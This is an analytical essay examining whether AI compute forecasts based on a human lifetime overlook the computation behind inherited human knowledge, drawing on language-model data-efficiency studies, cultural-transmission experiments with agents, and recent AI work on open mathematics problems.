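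The deaf children in Managua are a more extreme case, because they built a sign language with no adult to teach them one. Children can add something that was missing from their input, at least for the basic structure of a language.

### Grammar and fractions

For a first language, the experiments allow a rough estimate of how much choosing better text can help. A simple model in the first BabyLM round scored 63% on BLiMP with 10 million words and 75% with 100 million, a gain of 12 percentage points from ten times as much text. The best model in the review by Bazin and colleagues gained only 5 points from the same increase. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, GPT-2 scored about 5 points higher on a similar test with the best text than with the worst. Choosing better text therefore helped about as much as having 2.5 to 10 times more of it.

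That is at most one of the nearly five orders of magnitude between the keen reader and Qwen3. The estimate is crude because it combines two different tests, and RoBERTa's larger gain from GPT-4's conversations would give a higher figure. But none of the benefit came from real speech to children, and teachers who replied added almost nothing. On present evidence, most of the data gap in language must come from the learner, or from what the learner can see and do.

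Mathematics depends on teaching much more than language does. Children learn to talk without lessons, but adults whose language has no exact number words may never learn to count. Proofs also resemble parity more than sentences do, so a good order of topics and a well-timed hint could save a student far more work than they would save a child learning to talk.

Good textbooks can't explain why models need more text than students do, because models are trained on textbooks too. Suppose a student reads 20 mathematics textbooks of 200,000 tokens each, or 4 million tokens in total, by the end of a degree. A large model's training text contains far more mathematics than that. The student also gets exercises, corrections and answers to questions, and the success of distillation and reinforcement learning suggests that these account for part of the difference.

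There is no good basis for putting a number on that part. The BabyLM tests cover grammar, word meanings and everyday knowledge, but they don't measure how well a model trained on a schoolchild's lessons does on a school mathematics exam. The results of such a test would also be hard to interpret. A student starts school able to talk and with years of everyday experience with quantities, such as sharing out sweets, while a model trained only on 4 million tokens of mathematics would struggle to understand the questions.

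## Would AI have to repeat cultural accumulation in order to go beyond it?

Learning everything in every textbook would give a model only the knowledge people already have. Transformative AI should be able to add to that knowledge.

People produced today's knowledge through a process that used about 1e35 FLOP, most of it on things other than producing knowledge. If AI systems could extend that knowledge only by running a similar process, inheriting it would save them only the computation needed to reach today's level. But a system that has already learned the existing results may need only a modest amount of computation for each new one, in which case it would have to repeat very little of the process.

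### Learning that died with the learner

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued against expecting a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities like the one that separated humans from other apes. He said human abilities grew suddenly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

An animal learns throughout its life, but what it learned is lost when it dies. Its offspring inherit only its genes, which natural selection changes very slightly from one generation to the next. According to Pope, brains did an enormous amount of learning, but none of it accumulated until humans began to pass some of it on.

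Pope supposes that a brain makes two learning updates per second. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If only 1 part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in the culture, about 120,000 updates remain per generation. Culture would then advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

This treats one update in a brain as worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, but nobody knows how to compare them. The surviving fraction is also a guess, and much of what one person learns duplicates what their neighbours learn. Still, his argument requires only that the gap be very large.

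Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable waste to recover. They don't train millions of tiny models and then delete them, because one big training run gives better results for the same money. Each new model does start from scratch, so the computation behind the old one mostly goes unused. But if each run is ten times the size of the one before, all the earlier runs together come to only about 11% of the newest. Reusing them perfectly would gain very little. (If each run only doubled in size, the earlier runs would add up to about as much as the newest.)

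Pope therefore expects AI progress to be less abrupt than the human takeoff. He thinks it could still be fast if AI systems did AI research themselves or deliberately collected new data to learn from.

### Beaver dams and a magic spell

Jan Kulveit, in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, replies that Pope is wrong about the biology, because many animals pass on more than genes. Parents teach by example, mothers influence their young through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. Since so many species found ways to do this, Kulveit finds it surprising that evolution left such a large gain unused. Transmission between generations can't by itself explain why only humans advanced so rapidly.

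Kulveit's main example is mirror neurons, cells that fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another monkey do the same. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex behave this way, and he infers that monkeys have a high-capacity channel for copying their parents. This inference is shaky because the chimpanzees Herrmann and colleagues tested were far worse than toddlers at copying, so an animal may have the cells without being very good at imitation.

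Pope answered that the other channels have stopped passing on more with each generation. A young beaver that inherits a dam has a head start, but its descendants will get no more than it did, whereas human culture gives each generation a bigger head start. This answer describes the difference well, but it doesn't explain why human culture kept growing.

Kulveit suggests that cultural accumulation may have needed a discovery rather than more capacity to pass on information. He imagines a world in which reciting exactly the right 128 bits casts a spell that makes an animal 50% fitter. Any monkey could pass on 128 bits, but one would first have to discover the right ones. Symbolic language may have been a discovery of this sort. Kulveit compares it to putting a modem on each end of an old telephone line, which lets the same wire carry far more data.

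On this view, culture is a search that many brains run in parallel and that continues after they die. This search found fire, language and trade. If AI systems started a search of their own, their abilities might jump too. Kulveit doesn't predict this, because he thinks we understand the human case too poorly to draw conclusions about AI from it, in either direction.

That seems right, and the timing is hard to fit to any simple account of culture's advantage. A commenter on Kulveit's post points out that *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. If culture gave people a 100,000-fold advantage from the start, its effects took a long time to appear.

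Kulveit also doubts that AI training has so little waste. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4 in one chat, the idea would not carry over to the next. In this respect each conversation is like one of Pope's animals, which learns something and then dies. The loss is probably small when people ask for recipes, but it could be large when a model has spent three days on a research problem.

### One big model or a hundred small ones?

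Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on the cultural brain model, in which the risk of death rises with the square of brain size. In such a model, individuals have to learn from each other because big brains make death so much more likely and lives are short. Shah expects the cost of an AI model to rise only in proportion to its size, and an AI model doesn't have to age and die.

Suppose there are 100 things to discover, and each takes one unit of learning capacity. One learner could do it all, or 100 learners could discover one thing each and use two more units of capacity to learn from the others. With made-up units of cost, the totals are:

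| How cost rises with capacity | One learner | 100 learners |
|---|---|---|
| With the square, as for brains in the model | 10,000 | 900 |
| In proportion, as Shah assumes for AI | 100 | 300 |

Brains should therefore divide the work, while AI developers should build one big learner. Shah agrees that social learning would help an AI system catch up with people. He doesn't think it would help the system go further, because somebody still has to make each discovery, and sharing it only adds to the work.

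But Shah's assumption about AI is doubtful. Cotra estimates that training computation also rises with roughly the square of a model's size, the same pattern as for brains. Developers can avoid part of this increase by using only some of a model at a time, as DeepSeek does. The example also favors the group by assuming that two units can absorb what 99 others have found.

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) adds a stronger reason to think that AI can do without much of what culture does for people. Human learners get less than a million hours of experience, have one brain each of fixed power, and cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths thinks teaching, writing and language are largely ways around these three limits.

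Machines can copy data, and even the state of an unfinished computation, directly to one another. If a tiger kills a hunter, the hunter's knowledge of tigers is lost, but a robot could transmit what it had learned before the tiger reached it. Perfect copying makes a big difference to accumulation, because the knowledge of a population that loses nothing and keeps inventing never levels off.

However, copying a whole model is much easier than moving one piece of knowledge into a different model. A commenter on Kulveit's post notes that developers usually transfer such knowledge by distillation through written examples, which is a lot like teaching. Griffiths also expects machines to need something like language when they can't exchange data freely, as with space probes that have a slow link to Earth.

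Direct copying doesn't remove the computation needed for search. Griffiths compares culture to a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps many hypotheses, scores each against new evidence, and copies the better ones more often into the next round. One computer can hold a thousand hypotheses that would otherwise be spread across a thousand people. It doesn't need teaching to share them, but it still has to test each one. So the number of trials matters more to a developer than whether one system or many run them.

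### Why company might help

A single learner, however big, may run out of new things to learn from. For example, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result, which helped lead to quantum physics.

A system that acts can gather its own data, but in a small environment it soon settles on whatever works and stops seeing anything new. In a large environment, it may never happen to try the complicated behaviour that would be rewarded, which is the same problem as with the box of 40 switches.

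Other agents can help a learner by changing the problems it faces. A beginner who plays only against a grandmaster loses every game and gets no reward to learn from, but two beginners who play each other will both win sometimes, and each has to improve as the other does to keep winning. Competition for resources also pushes agents to try what their rivals have neglected, and a group can divide its work among specialists.

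These are good reasons to keep a variety of learners, but one developer can do that within a single project. AlphaStar, for example, trained against several pools of opponents, each of which forced it to learn particular strategies.

Variety doesn't guarantee continued progress. In two-player contests, the range of worthwhile strategies shrinks as the players improve. When invention takes a lot of effort, agents can do better by copying, but then there is less and less worth copying. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues concede that the multi-agent algorithms of 2024 "still fail at compounding innovation", where each advance creates the conditions for the next.

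### Generations of agents

Agents must be able to learn from one another before they can accumulate culture. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes a DeepMind agent that could learn this way. The agent moved around a simulated landscape and earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it had to discover. With five spheres, a random guess at the order had a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

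In tests, the agent found a human player who knew the order, followed that person, and kept to the same route after the person had left. Each puzzle had two equally good routes, and the agent consistently took the one it had seen, so it was copying and not just solving the puzzle. It did this in places it had not seen during training, without any change to its parameters.

The agent learned to copy because copying earned points. It trained with an expert that sometimes disappeared, and it had a memory and a built-in tendency to pay attention to the expert. The expert also had to reveal something useful, because in the simplest kind of environment, an agent that can already see everything that affects its reward has no reason to watch anyone else.

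This is a single step of transmission, from expert to learner. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) chained such steps together on three puzzles: remembering a sequence of digits, finding goals on a grid in the right order, and planning a short route between cities without seeing where all of them were.

In one version of the experiment, each agent tried the same puzzle several times. At first it could always watch the best agent of the previous generation. The chance of seeing that agent fell from trial to trial and was zero by the last one. The experimenters then chose the best performer for the next generation to watch. In another version, a generation lasted a whole training run, and each new agent started with random parameters.

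On all three puzzles, successive generations of agents did better than one agent that learned for the same total time. In the digits task, agents trained after one round of accumulation beat a lone agent that had trained for as long as five generations. The comparison seems to include only one agent's experience per generation, although each generation contained several agents, so the advantage may be smaller when measured by total computation.

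Part of the advantage came from starting afresh. Cook and colleagues think the lone agent committed too early to what it learned first. When they reset the last two layers of its network during training, it improved without any culture. Combining resets with generations worked best. Replacing an old learner with a new one was sometimes useful in this experiment, although Shah counts it as an advantage that an AI need not die.

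The teachers also had to make some mistakes. When agents trained with a teacher that was too accurate, they relied on it and explored too little to improve on it later. When the teacher was too random, they didn't learn to copy. Even the successful agents on the grid usually did slightly worse in the last trial or two, when they had little or no help.

Cook and colleagues report sustained improvement over the generations, but their puzzles have a best possible score. Once an agent has learned all the digits or found the shortest route, it can't improve further. The experiment therefore shows that artificial agents can build on each other's work, but not whether they would keep improving in a world as large as ours.

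### Sharing half-finished proofs

Language models can pass on what they find as text, which suits mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes four versions of the system. In the simplest, several agents work independently, each trying a proof, reading the error messages and trying again. In the most elaborate, the agents share a pool of proof sketches, which other models rank by plausibility and novelty. The agents in this version can also call on a separate system that fills in missing parts of proofs.

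DeepMind's researchers used the elaborate version on 353 open problems and solved nine. They later found that the simple version could also solve all nine, although it cost more on the hardest. Sharing seems to have saved money in this case without making more problems solvable. But the comparison started from problems the elaborate version had already solved, and that version had other advantages besides the shared pool.

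*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) also mentions that, on a different set of open conjectures, giving an agent a lasting memory and the ability to delegate work to subagents made no difference to its accuracy. Neither did an offline library of mathematics papers. Perhaps the models had already learned, during training, most of what they could use from the library.

Both tests score each problem separately, so they don't measure whether agents that added every solution to a shared collection would improve steadily over many generations or soon level off.

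Some AI results have already become part of human culture, where people can build on them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026), human researchers adapted the proof's main technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture.

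### What does a new theorem cost?

The unit distance conjecture is one of more than a thousand problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. These problems have become a popular test of whether AI can find new results, but announcements of successes don't show how much effort they took, because companies seldom report failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (January 2026) reported on a database of attempts in which AI succeeded only 1–2% of the time, mostly on the easier problems.

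In September, Epoch AI published a fairer test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he thought were interesting and difficult, and five models had one attempt at each. They had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, without human help, for at most $300 and within 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom report that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and that the other four models solved none.

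The failures cost far more than the successes. Sixty-eight attempts at $300 come to about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. But Epoch had metered Astra at an older model's prices. Its failed attempts actually cost $545–572 each, which brings the run to about $37,000. The run also produced a third solution, for $405, which Epoch didn't count because it was over the limit. If we count it, each solution cost about $12,000.

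More money bought a few more results. Across all of Epoch's attempts, including some with bigger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures for over $220,000, or about $44,000 each. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Some of the money paid for duplicate solutions. Astra solved one problem six times, using what seem to be only three different arguments. Agents working independently, like isolated people, can spend a lot of effort rediscovering what others have already found.

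We can roughly compare this with human thought. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and performs 4e14 useful FLOP per second, $10,000 buys 5,000 hours, or about 7e21 FLOP. At Cotra's rate, a brain performs about the same amount in a working year of 2,000 hours. The $10,000 probably buys less computation than this, because the price of using a model covers more than the chips, and chips usually do less useful work when running a model than when training one. At 7e21 FLOP each, about 450 such results would use as much computation as training DeepSeek's base model on text.

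Later results seem to have taken even less computation. On 6 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 of about 4,000 long-standing problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that a solution took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. If each failed attempt also took three hours, the total comes to about 32 hours per solved problem. The failed attempts may well have taken longer, but OpenAI hasn't released data on them.

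By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The earlier price of $10,000 or more was for one model with one set-up in September, so it is already out of date as an estimate of what a new theorem costs.

### Correct, but not yet understood

A proof that passes Lean's checks is almost certainly correct if the Lean statement matches the original problem. Epoch used AI to write 18 of its 68 statements, and Bloom reviewed them. OpenAI's results are less secure. Hindustan Times reports that only 127 of the solutions came with Lean code, while Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) gives about 300 roughly a week and a half later. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has withdrawn three of its 722 manuscripts, and that none of the three had a Lean proof.

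djbinder (2026) makes a bigger claim in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, that an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, on 20 November. A single forum post is not enough to establish that.

Even a correct proof may contain little that is new. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to a known method, which everyone had missed, can solve a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell when this has happened. They say people have not yet properly digested Astra's five solutions. In an open letter, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, worried that companies might close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. If so, theorems would accumulate faster than anyone's ability to build on them.

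A machine may also have less need to make its results easy to understand. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. A computer can solve it from any position in 20 moves or fewer with a gigantic lookup table that hardly anyone could learn. The fastest people use methods that take about 50 moves but fit in a booklet, so others can inherit them.

None of these systems had to repeat the history of mathematics first. One of the conjectures that Astra disproved, from 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought that the largest of *n* such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra built a counterexample using linear algebra, which it had inherited from people.

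The unit distance proof gives an idea of how much work such an inheritance saves. In ordinary mathematical writing, the proof took 18 pages. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive from first principles a deep result that was missing from Lean's library. The 18-page version could just cite that result.

The systems also inherited the questions. Erdős and other mathematicians had already identified questions worth asking, and Bloom chose the most promising from more than 600 open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research, and their test doesn't measure it. An AI system that had to choose its own questions might use most of its computation on ones that produce no useful results, as people have.

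Mathematics is also unusually easy to extend, because a computer can check a proof soon after a model has written it, and a theorem stays proved. In most other sciences, a new result depends on observations that reasoning alone cannot supply. Pope imagines an AI system getting better at bioengineering by quickly collecting and analysing new biological data. The system could inherit everything biologists have written down and copy each new finding perfectly, but collecting new data would still mean waiting for cells to grow.

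## How does the omission change a forecast built on the lifetime anchor?

A forecaster who wants to correct for inherited computation can write the computation needed to train TAI as a product of three numbers:

requirement = L × k × c

L is the computation of one lifetime, 1e24 FLOP. The inefficiency factor, k, is how many times more computation AI needs than a brain to learn the same things, and Cotra's median for it is 1,000. The inheritance factor, c, is L plus any inherited computation the developer has to supply, all divided by L. Cotra's estimate leaves out c, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

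To turn a higher requirement into a delay, we need to know how fast training runs grow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM a year. With k at 1,000 and the earlier estimates of what inherited work took, the possibilities are:

| What the developer pays for | c | Requirement (FLOP) | Increase | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
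| Nothing, because the AI inherits everything through data | 1 | 1e27 | None | None |
| Live teaching | 1.1 to 2.3 | 1.1e27 to 2.3e27 | 0.04 to 0.35 OOM | 3 weeks to 6 months |
| A share of past work for each learner | 2 to 13 | 2e27 to 1.3e28 | 0.3 to 1.1 OOM | 5 to 19 months |
| Making the discoveries again | 1e6 to 1e11 | 1e33 to 1e38 | 6 to 11 OOM | 9 to 16 years |

The low figure for live teaching counts the time of parents and teachers, and the high figure counts a simulated classroom with 24 classmates. For rediscovery, the low figure counts only research, and the high figure counts everything human brains have ever done, which is surely too much.

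The share of past work delays nothing unless the developer really has to do that work.

Live teaching could cost more than the table suggests if the teachers are human. A child gets about 26,000 hours of parental attention. A model that needed 1,000 times as much would take 26 million hours, or 13,000 people working full-time for a year. Paying them $20 an hour would cost $520 million, a large item in the developer's budget that would add nothing to its FLOP count.

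Multiplying k by c also assumes that AI is as inefficient at rediscovery as it is at learning. If AI could rediscover things as efficiently as people did, we should add the inherited work to the 1e27 FLOP instead. The largest share, 1.2e25 FLOP, would then raise the requirement by about 1%, while rediscovery would raise it by 3 to 8 orders of magnitude.

### Why the last delay is not a forecast

The figure of 9 to 16 years assumes that training runs keep growing fivefold every year. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for past growth is four to six times a year, which would only widen the range to 8 to 18 years. The much bigger problem is that the trend depends on spending, which can't grow at this rate for long.

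Training costs have been rising 3.5 times a year. Suppose the largest run today costs $500 million (a made-up figure). If that trend continued, a run using 6 OOM more compute would cost about $23 trillion, roughly a fifth of annual world output. A run using 11 OOM more would cost over a thousand times that output.

The trend may slow well before that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total was tripling. If the two companies kept growing that much faster than everyone else, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world can build data centres.

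Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require this spending to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI had started to dramatically accelerate the economy. But TAI means AI that transforms the economy, so a forecast can't use that acceleration to explain how developers reach TAI.

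If spending stopped growing, training compute would grow only through better chips. Their performance per dollar improves by about 0.17 OOM a year, so the last delay would be 35 to 65 years.

Better algorithms shorten the delays in the table. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an estimate that effective computation, which counts algorithmic progress as well as hardware, has been growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, or about one order of magnitude. At that rate, the delays shrink by about a third. Applying that rate seems fair for teaching, but nobody has measured whether algorithms improve as quickly at making discoveries that aren't in the training data.

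### Reading more than any person can

The inheritance factor, c, could also be less than 1, because a model can read far more of what people have worked out than any person can. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) estimates that a person takes in about 1e10 bits of carefully chosen text and speech, or 1% of the roughly 1e12 bits of accumulated human knowledge. If reading the other 99% spared a model nine-tenths of the thinking a person has to do, c would be 0.1 and TAI would arrive about 17 months earlier. Both the 1% and the nine-tenths are guesses, and the nine-tenths is only an illustration.

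Another commenter on the same post suggests that the brain is an inefficient size for a machine to copy. An animal has to live twice as long to get twice as much experience, so bigger brains may have evolved to make the most of a short life. A developer can get more text much more easily, and could perhaps match a person with a smaller model that reads more. Someone replied that this saves little, because what matters is roughly the size of the model multiplied by the length of training, and that a bigger model learns faster from new data, which may be the more useful ability.

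Wide reading is also part of why k is so large. Cotra counts GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of reading as evidence of inefficiency, but some of that reading taught it French, law and chemistry, which few people know all at once. A developer could skip much of it if TAI needed only what one good scientist knows. But if TAI needs to know everything a hospital's staff know between them, a single lifetime was the wrong quantity to multiply by 1,000, because the staff have had hundreds of lifetimes in total. In that case, the model's wide reading may only make up for the knowledge that one lifetime leaves out.

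I would not lower the estimate much for this omission. Models have been trained on more text than any person reads for years now, and their training has used more computation than a human lifetime does.

### Paying for the missing teacher twice

Cotra's thousandfold adjustment may already include some of the extra computation a model needs because it has no teacher. Her first reason for the adjustment is that models need far more data than people do, and people may need less data partly because other people teach them. A forecaster who keeps k at 1,000 and then adds live teaching to c could be counting some of the same computation twice.

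One way to decide whether computation belongs in k or c is to ask what would make it unnecessary. If better lessons would let the model learn from less text, the computation is already in k. If the result isn't in any record, lessons can't supply it, and the computation belongs in c.

The experiments with small language models suggest how large the overlap might be. Choosing better text helped at most about as much as having ten times as much data. For a model of fixed size, training on a tenth of the data takes a tenth of the computation, so poor teaching could account for up to 1 of the 3 OOM in Cotra's adjustment. That is more than live teaching would add to the estimate, and about as much as the largest share of past work would add. Someone who uses Cotra's full adjustment should therefore probably add nothing for teaching.

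The overlap could be larger. The commenter who estimated how much a person reads thinks most internet text is rubbish, while people have spent thousands of years perfecting what to teach children and in what order. If the commenter is right, teaching could account for much more of k. The experiments are evidence against this for grammar, but not for mathematics.

Cotra's other reasons for the adjustment have little to do with culture. She didn't give each reason its own number, so we can't tell exactly how much of the 3 orders of magnitude to subtract.

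A model may need a thousand textbooks to learn what a student learns from one, but that ratio doesn't measure how much computation it would take to rediscover the same knowledge without any textbooks.

### Byrnes's argument for a smaller number

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that k could be well below 1, so that training TAI might take less than 1e24 FLOP. His argument assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, that people could understand this algorithm, and that somebody will eventually work it out. Byrnes didn't fully believe these assumptions, but wanted to see what would follow from them.

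If they are true, the data needs of current models are irrelevant, because a system that learns as a brain does should need about as much data as a brain. It also doesn't matter that companies could have afforded 1e24 FLOP years ago (about $10 million in 2019), because the algorithm they would have needed hasn't been discovered.

Byrnes also thinks Cotra's comparison with manufactured goods counts human inefficiency twice. Running her estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain would take about 200 kilowatts on the hardware he had in mind. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the computer is already 10,000 times less efficient. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human artefacts are generally worse than their natural counterparts would give 200 megawatts, which makes no sense.

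He also gives a reason to go below 1. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can do so far more slowly by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as the calculator multiplies them. Similarly, a brain might use 30 neurons to produce a regular rhythm that a programmer could write as a sine function in one line. The figure of 1e15 FLOP/s is for imitating the neurons, and a program that did the same job directly might need far less computation.

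This is a good argument that k could be small if its assumptions hold, but it relies on human teaching materials. Byrnes expects similar algorithms to reach similar abilities when they learn from similar data, and a person's data includes what parents and schools teach. He expects developers to train the system mostly on YouTube videos, books and virtual worlds, then finish with a little real-world practice. c stays at 1 only because the developer can use videos and books that people have made.

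Suppose k is 0.1. With human records, the requirement is 1e23 FLOP. Without them, a brain-like system would start where the first humans did, and even the lowest figure for rediscovery would raise the requirement to 1e29 FLOP. Byrnes's argument lowers the compute needed for rediscovery along with everything else, but it gives no reason to think that a system could skip rediscovery without inheriting what humans have already learned.

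### A lower bound or a best guess

How much the omission matters also depends on what someone wants the anchor for. A cautious planner might ask for the least computation that could produce TAI, while a forecaster predicting a date needs to know how much it will probably take.

For the planner, a lifetime is a plausible lower bound on the compute needed to train TAI. The omission weakens that bound only if AI has to spend compute on the work people inherit, and then the bound is still true but too low to be much use. Training runs have passed 1e24 FLOP without producing TAI, which is also consistent with a lower bound. The bound could be false if the inefficiency factor is below 1, as Byrnes suggests, or if wide reading saves AI a lot of compute.

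An increase of about one order of magnitude now makes a noticeable difference to a date based on the anchor alone. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run of 1e27 FLOP is about five months away from that one. Including the largest share of past work raises the requirement to 1.3e28 FLOP, which is two years away from it.

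The omission makes little difference compared with the forecast's uncertainty. Cotra gave k a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude, so her distribution already allows for requirements far above 1.3e28 FLOP.

Rediscovery would change the forecast more, but a forecaster may consider it unlikely. If the chance of having to rediscover everything is 5%, the average requirement, measured in orders of magnitude, rises by about 0.4, while the median hardly moves. There would probably be no delay, with a small chance of a very long one, so summarising the forecast as a delay of a few months would be misleading.

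### A small part of Cotra's forecast

Even a large correction to the lifetime anchor barely moves Cotra's overall forecast, because she gave that anchor only 5% of the weight. She gave 65% to three neural network anchors, which assume that TAI needs a model somewhat larger than a brain, trained on as much data as current trends suggest it would need. These three differ in how long the model has to act before it gets feedback, from seconds to years. Another 10% went to the genome anchor, based on the amount of information in human DNA, and 10% to the evolution anchor. The last 10% covered the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

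The effect of the weight is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose that, by some date, developers have an 80% chance of having enough computation if the lifetime anchor is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Suppose also that adding 1 OOM to the anchor lowers the 80% to 75%, while rediscovery lowers it to 20%. The overall chance of TAI being affordable is then:

| Weight on the lifetime anchor | No correction | 1 OOM higher | Rediscovery |
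|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.0% | 22.8% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 20.0% |

Rediscovery lowers the forecast by 3 percentage points with Cotra's weight on the lifetime anchor, and by 30 points with a weight of 50%. A correction of one order of magnitude has only a minor effect at either weight.

Including rediscovery would also raise the lifetime anchor's requirement to between 1e33 and 1e38 FLOP, which is within the range of Cotra's median estimates for the neural network anchors, about 1e31 to 1e38. Someone who fully accepted the objection would end up close to what Cotra already believed for other reasons.

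Correcting the omission might make the anchor more credible, though it would also predict a later date. About 30% of Cotra's original distribution for the anchor fell in the range she ruled out as already affordable, so she lowered her confidence in it. A higher requirement would have put less of the distribution in that range, and the anchor would have deserved slightly more weight.

Other mistakes affected the forecast more than this omission. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the high and low ones cancelled out and keeping only the most plausible one gives almost the same answer. The assumed growth rate mattered more. Cotra expected effective computation to grow 3.6 times a year, but the actual figure was 10.7. Growing by 12 OOM takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second, a difference of ten years. Adding 1 OOM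 for inherited computation delays the forecast by one or two years.

### Those who gave the anchor more weight

In 2022, after Google announced PaLM, some readers of Cotra's report gave the lifetime anchor more weight. One said he no longer accepted her argument that somebody would already have built TAI if it took so little computation. Given how capable PaLM was, a better training method might get much more out of the same data and computation, so developers might have lacked only the right algorithm. Models had also become better at learning a task from a few examples, which weakened the objection that they need far more examples than people do.

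Another reader combined the anchor with Byrnes's guess that developers would need 10 to 100 full training runs to find the right settings. This puts the requirement only 1 to 2 orders of magnitude above the computation of one lifetime. Keeping Cotra's other assumptions, the reader estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2035.

Critics answered that bees can also learn from a few examples, so this ability doesn't show that a model is close to human intelligence. They wanted to see skill at short tasks carry over to long ones with unexpectedly little extra training. This is hard to judge because Cotra's other anchors also predict gradual improvement at longer tasks.

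PaLM's abilities, which persuaded people to give the lifetime anchor more weight, came largely from human text. They are therefore also evidence that models inherit human work through data, and when models do so, the omission does no harm. They are weaker evidence about research, where some of the answers aren't in the text.

Cotra moved her own median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040 in 2022, mostly for reasons unrelated to the lifetime anchor. The most important reason in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* is that AI might be transformative without doing nearly all scientific work. Automating most AI research might be enough, because the resulting systems could automate the rest. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. That correction is about as large as the one for the largest share of past work, but in the opposite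 direction.

She wrote that if a model performed well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime, this would be evidence that ordinary training can match human sample efficiency. Small models have since come close to this on common points of grammar, but not on everyday knowledge. By her test, the case for the lifetime anchor is somewhat stronger than it was in 2020.

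A footnote to the same post suggests that c may differ between fields. Cotra thinks most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. If so, a model would inherit more of the programmers' work from code than of the biologists' work from papers. Cotra also says companies could record what engineers type as they work, which would capture some of the steps missing from the finished code.

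Cotra now works at METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and her more recent forecasts have been too cautious about software in particular. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) says that the software forecasts she made in January already felt much too conservative. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is less clear-cut about mathematics. She first decided that AI had proved her wrong about getting a paper into a top journal, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. We would expect rapid progress in software if code passes on most of its programmers' reasoning, but programs are also unusually easy to test, so inherited reasoning can't be the only explanation.
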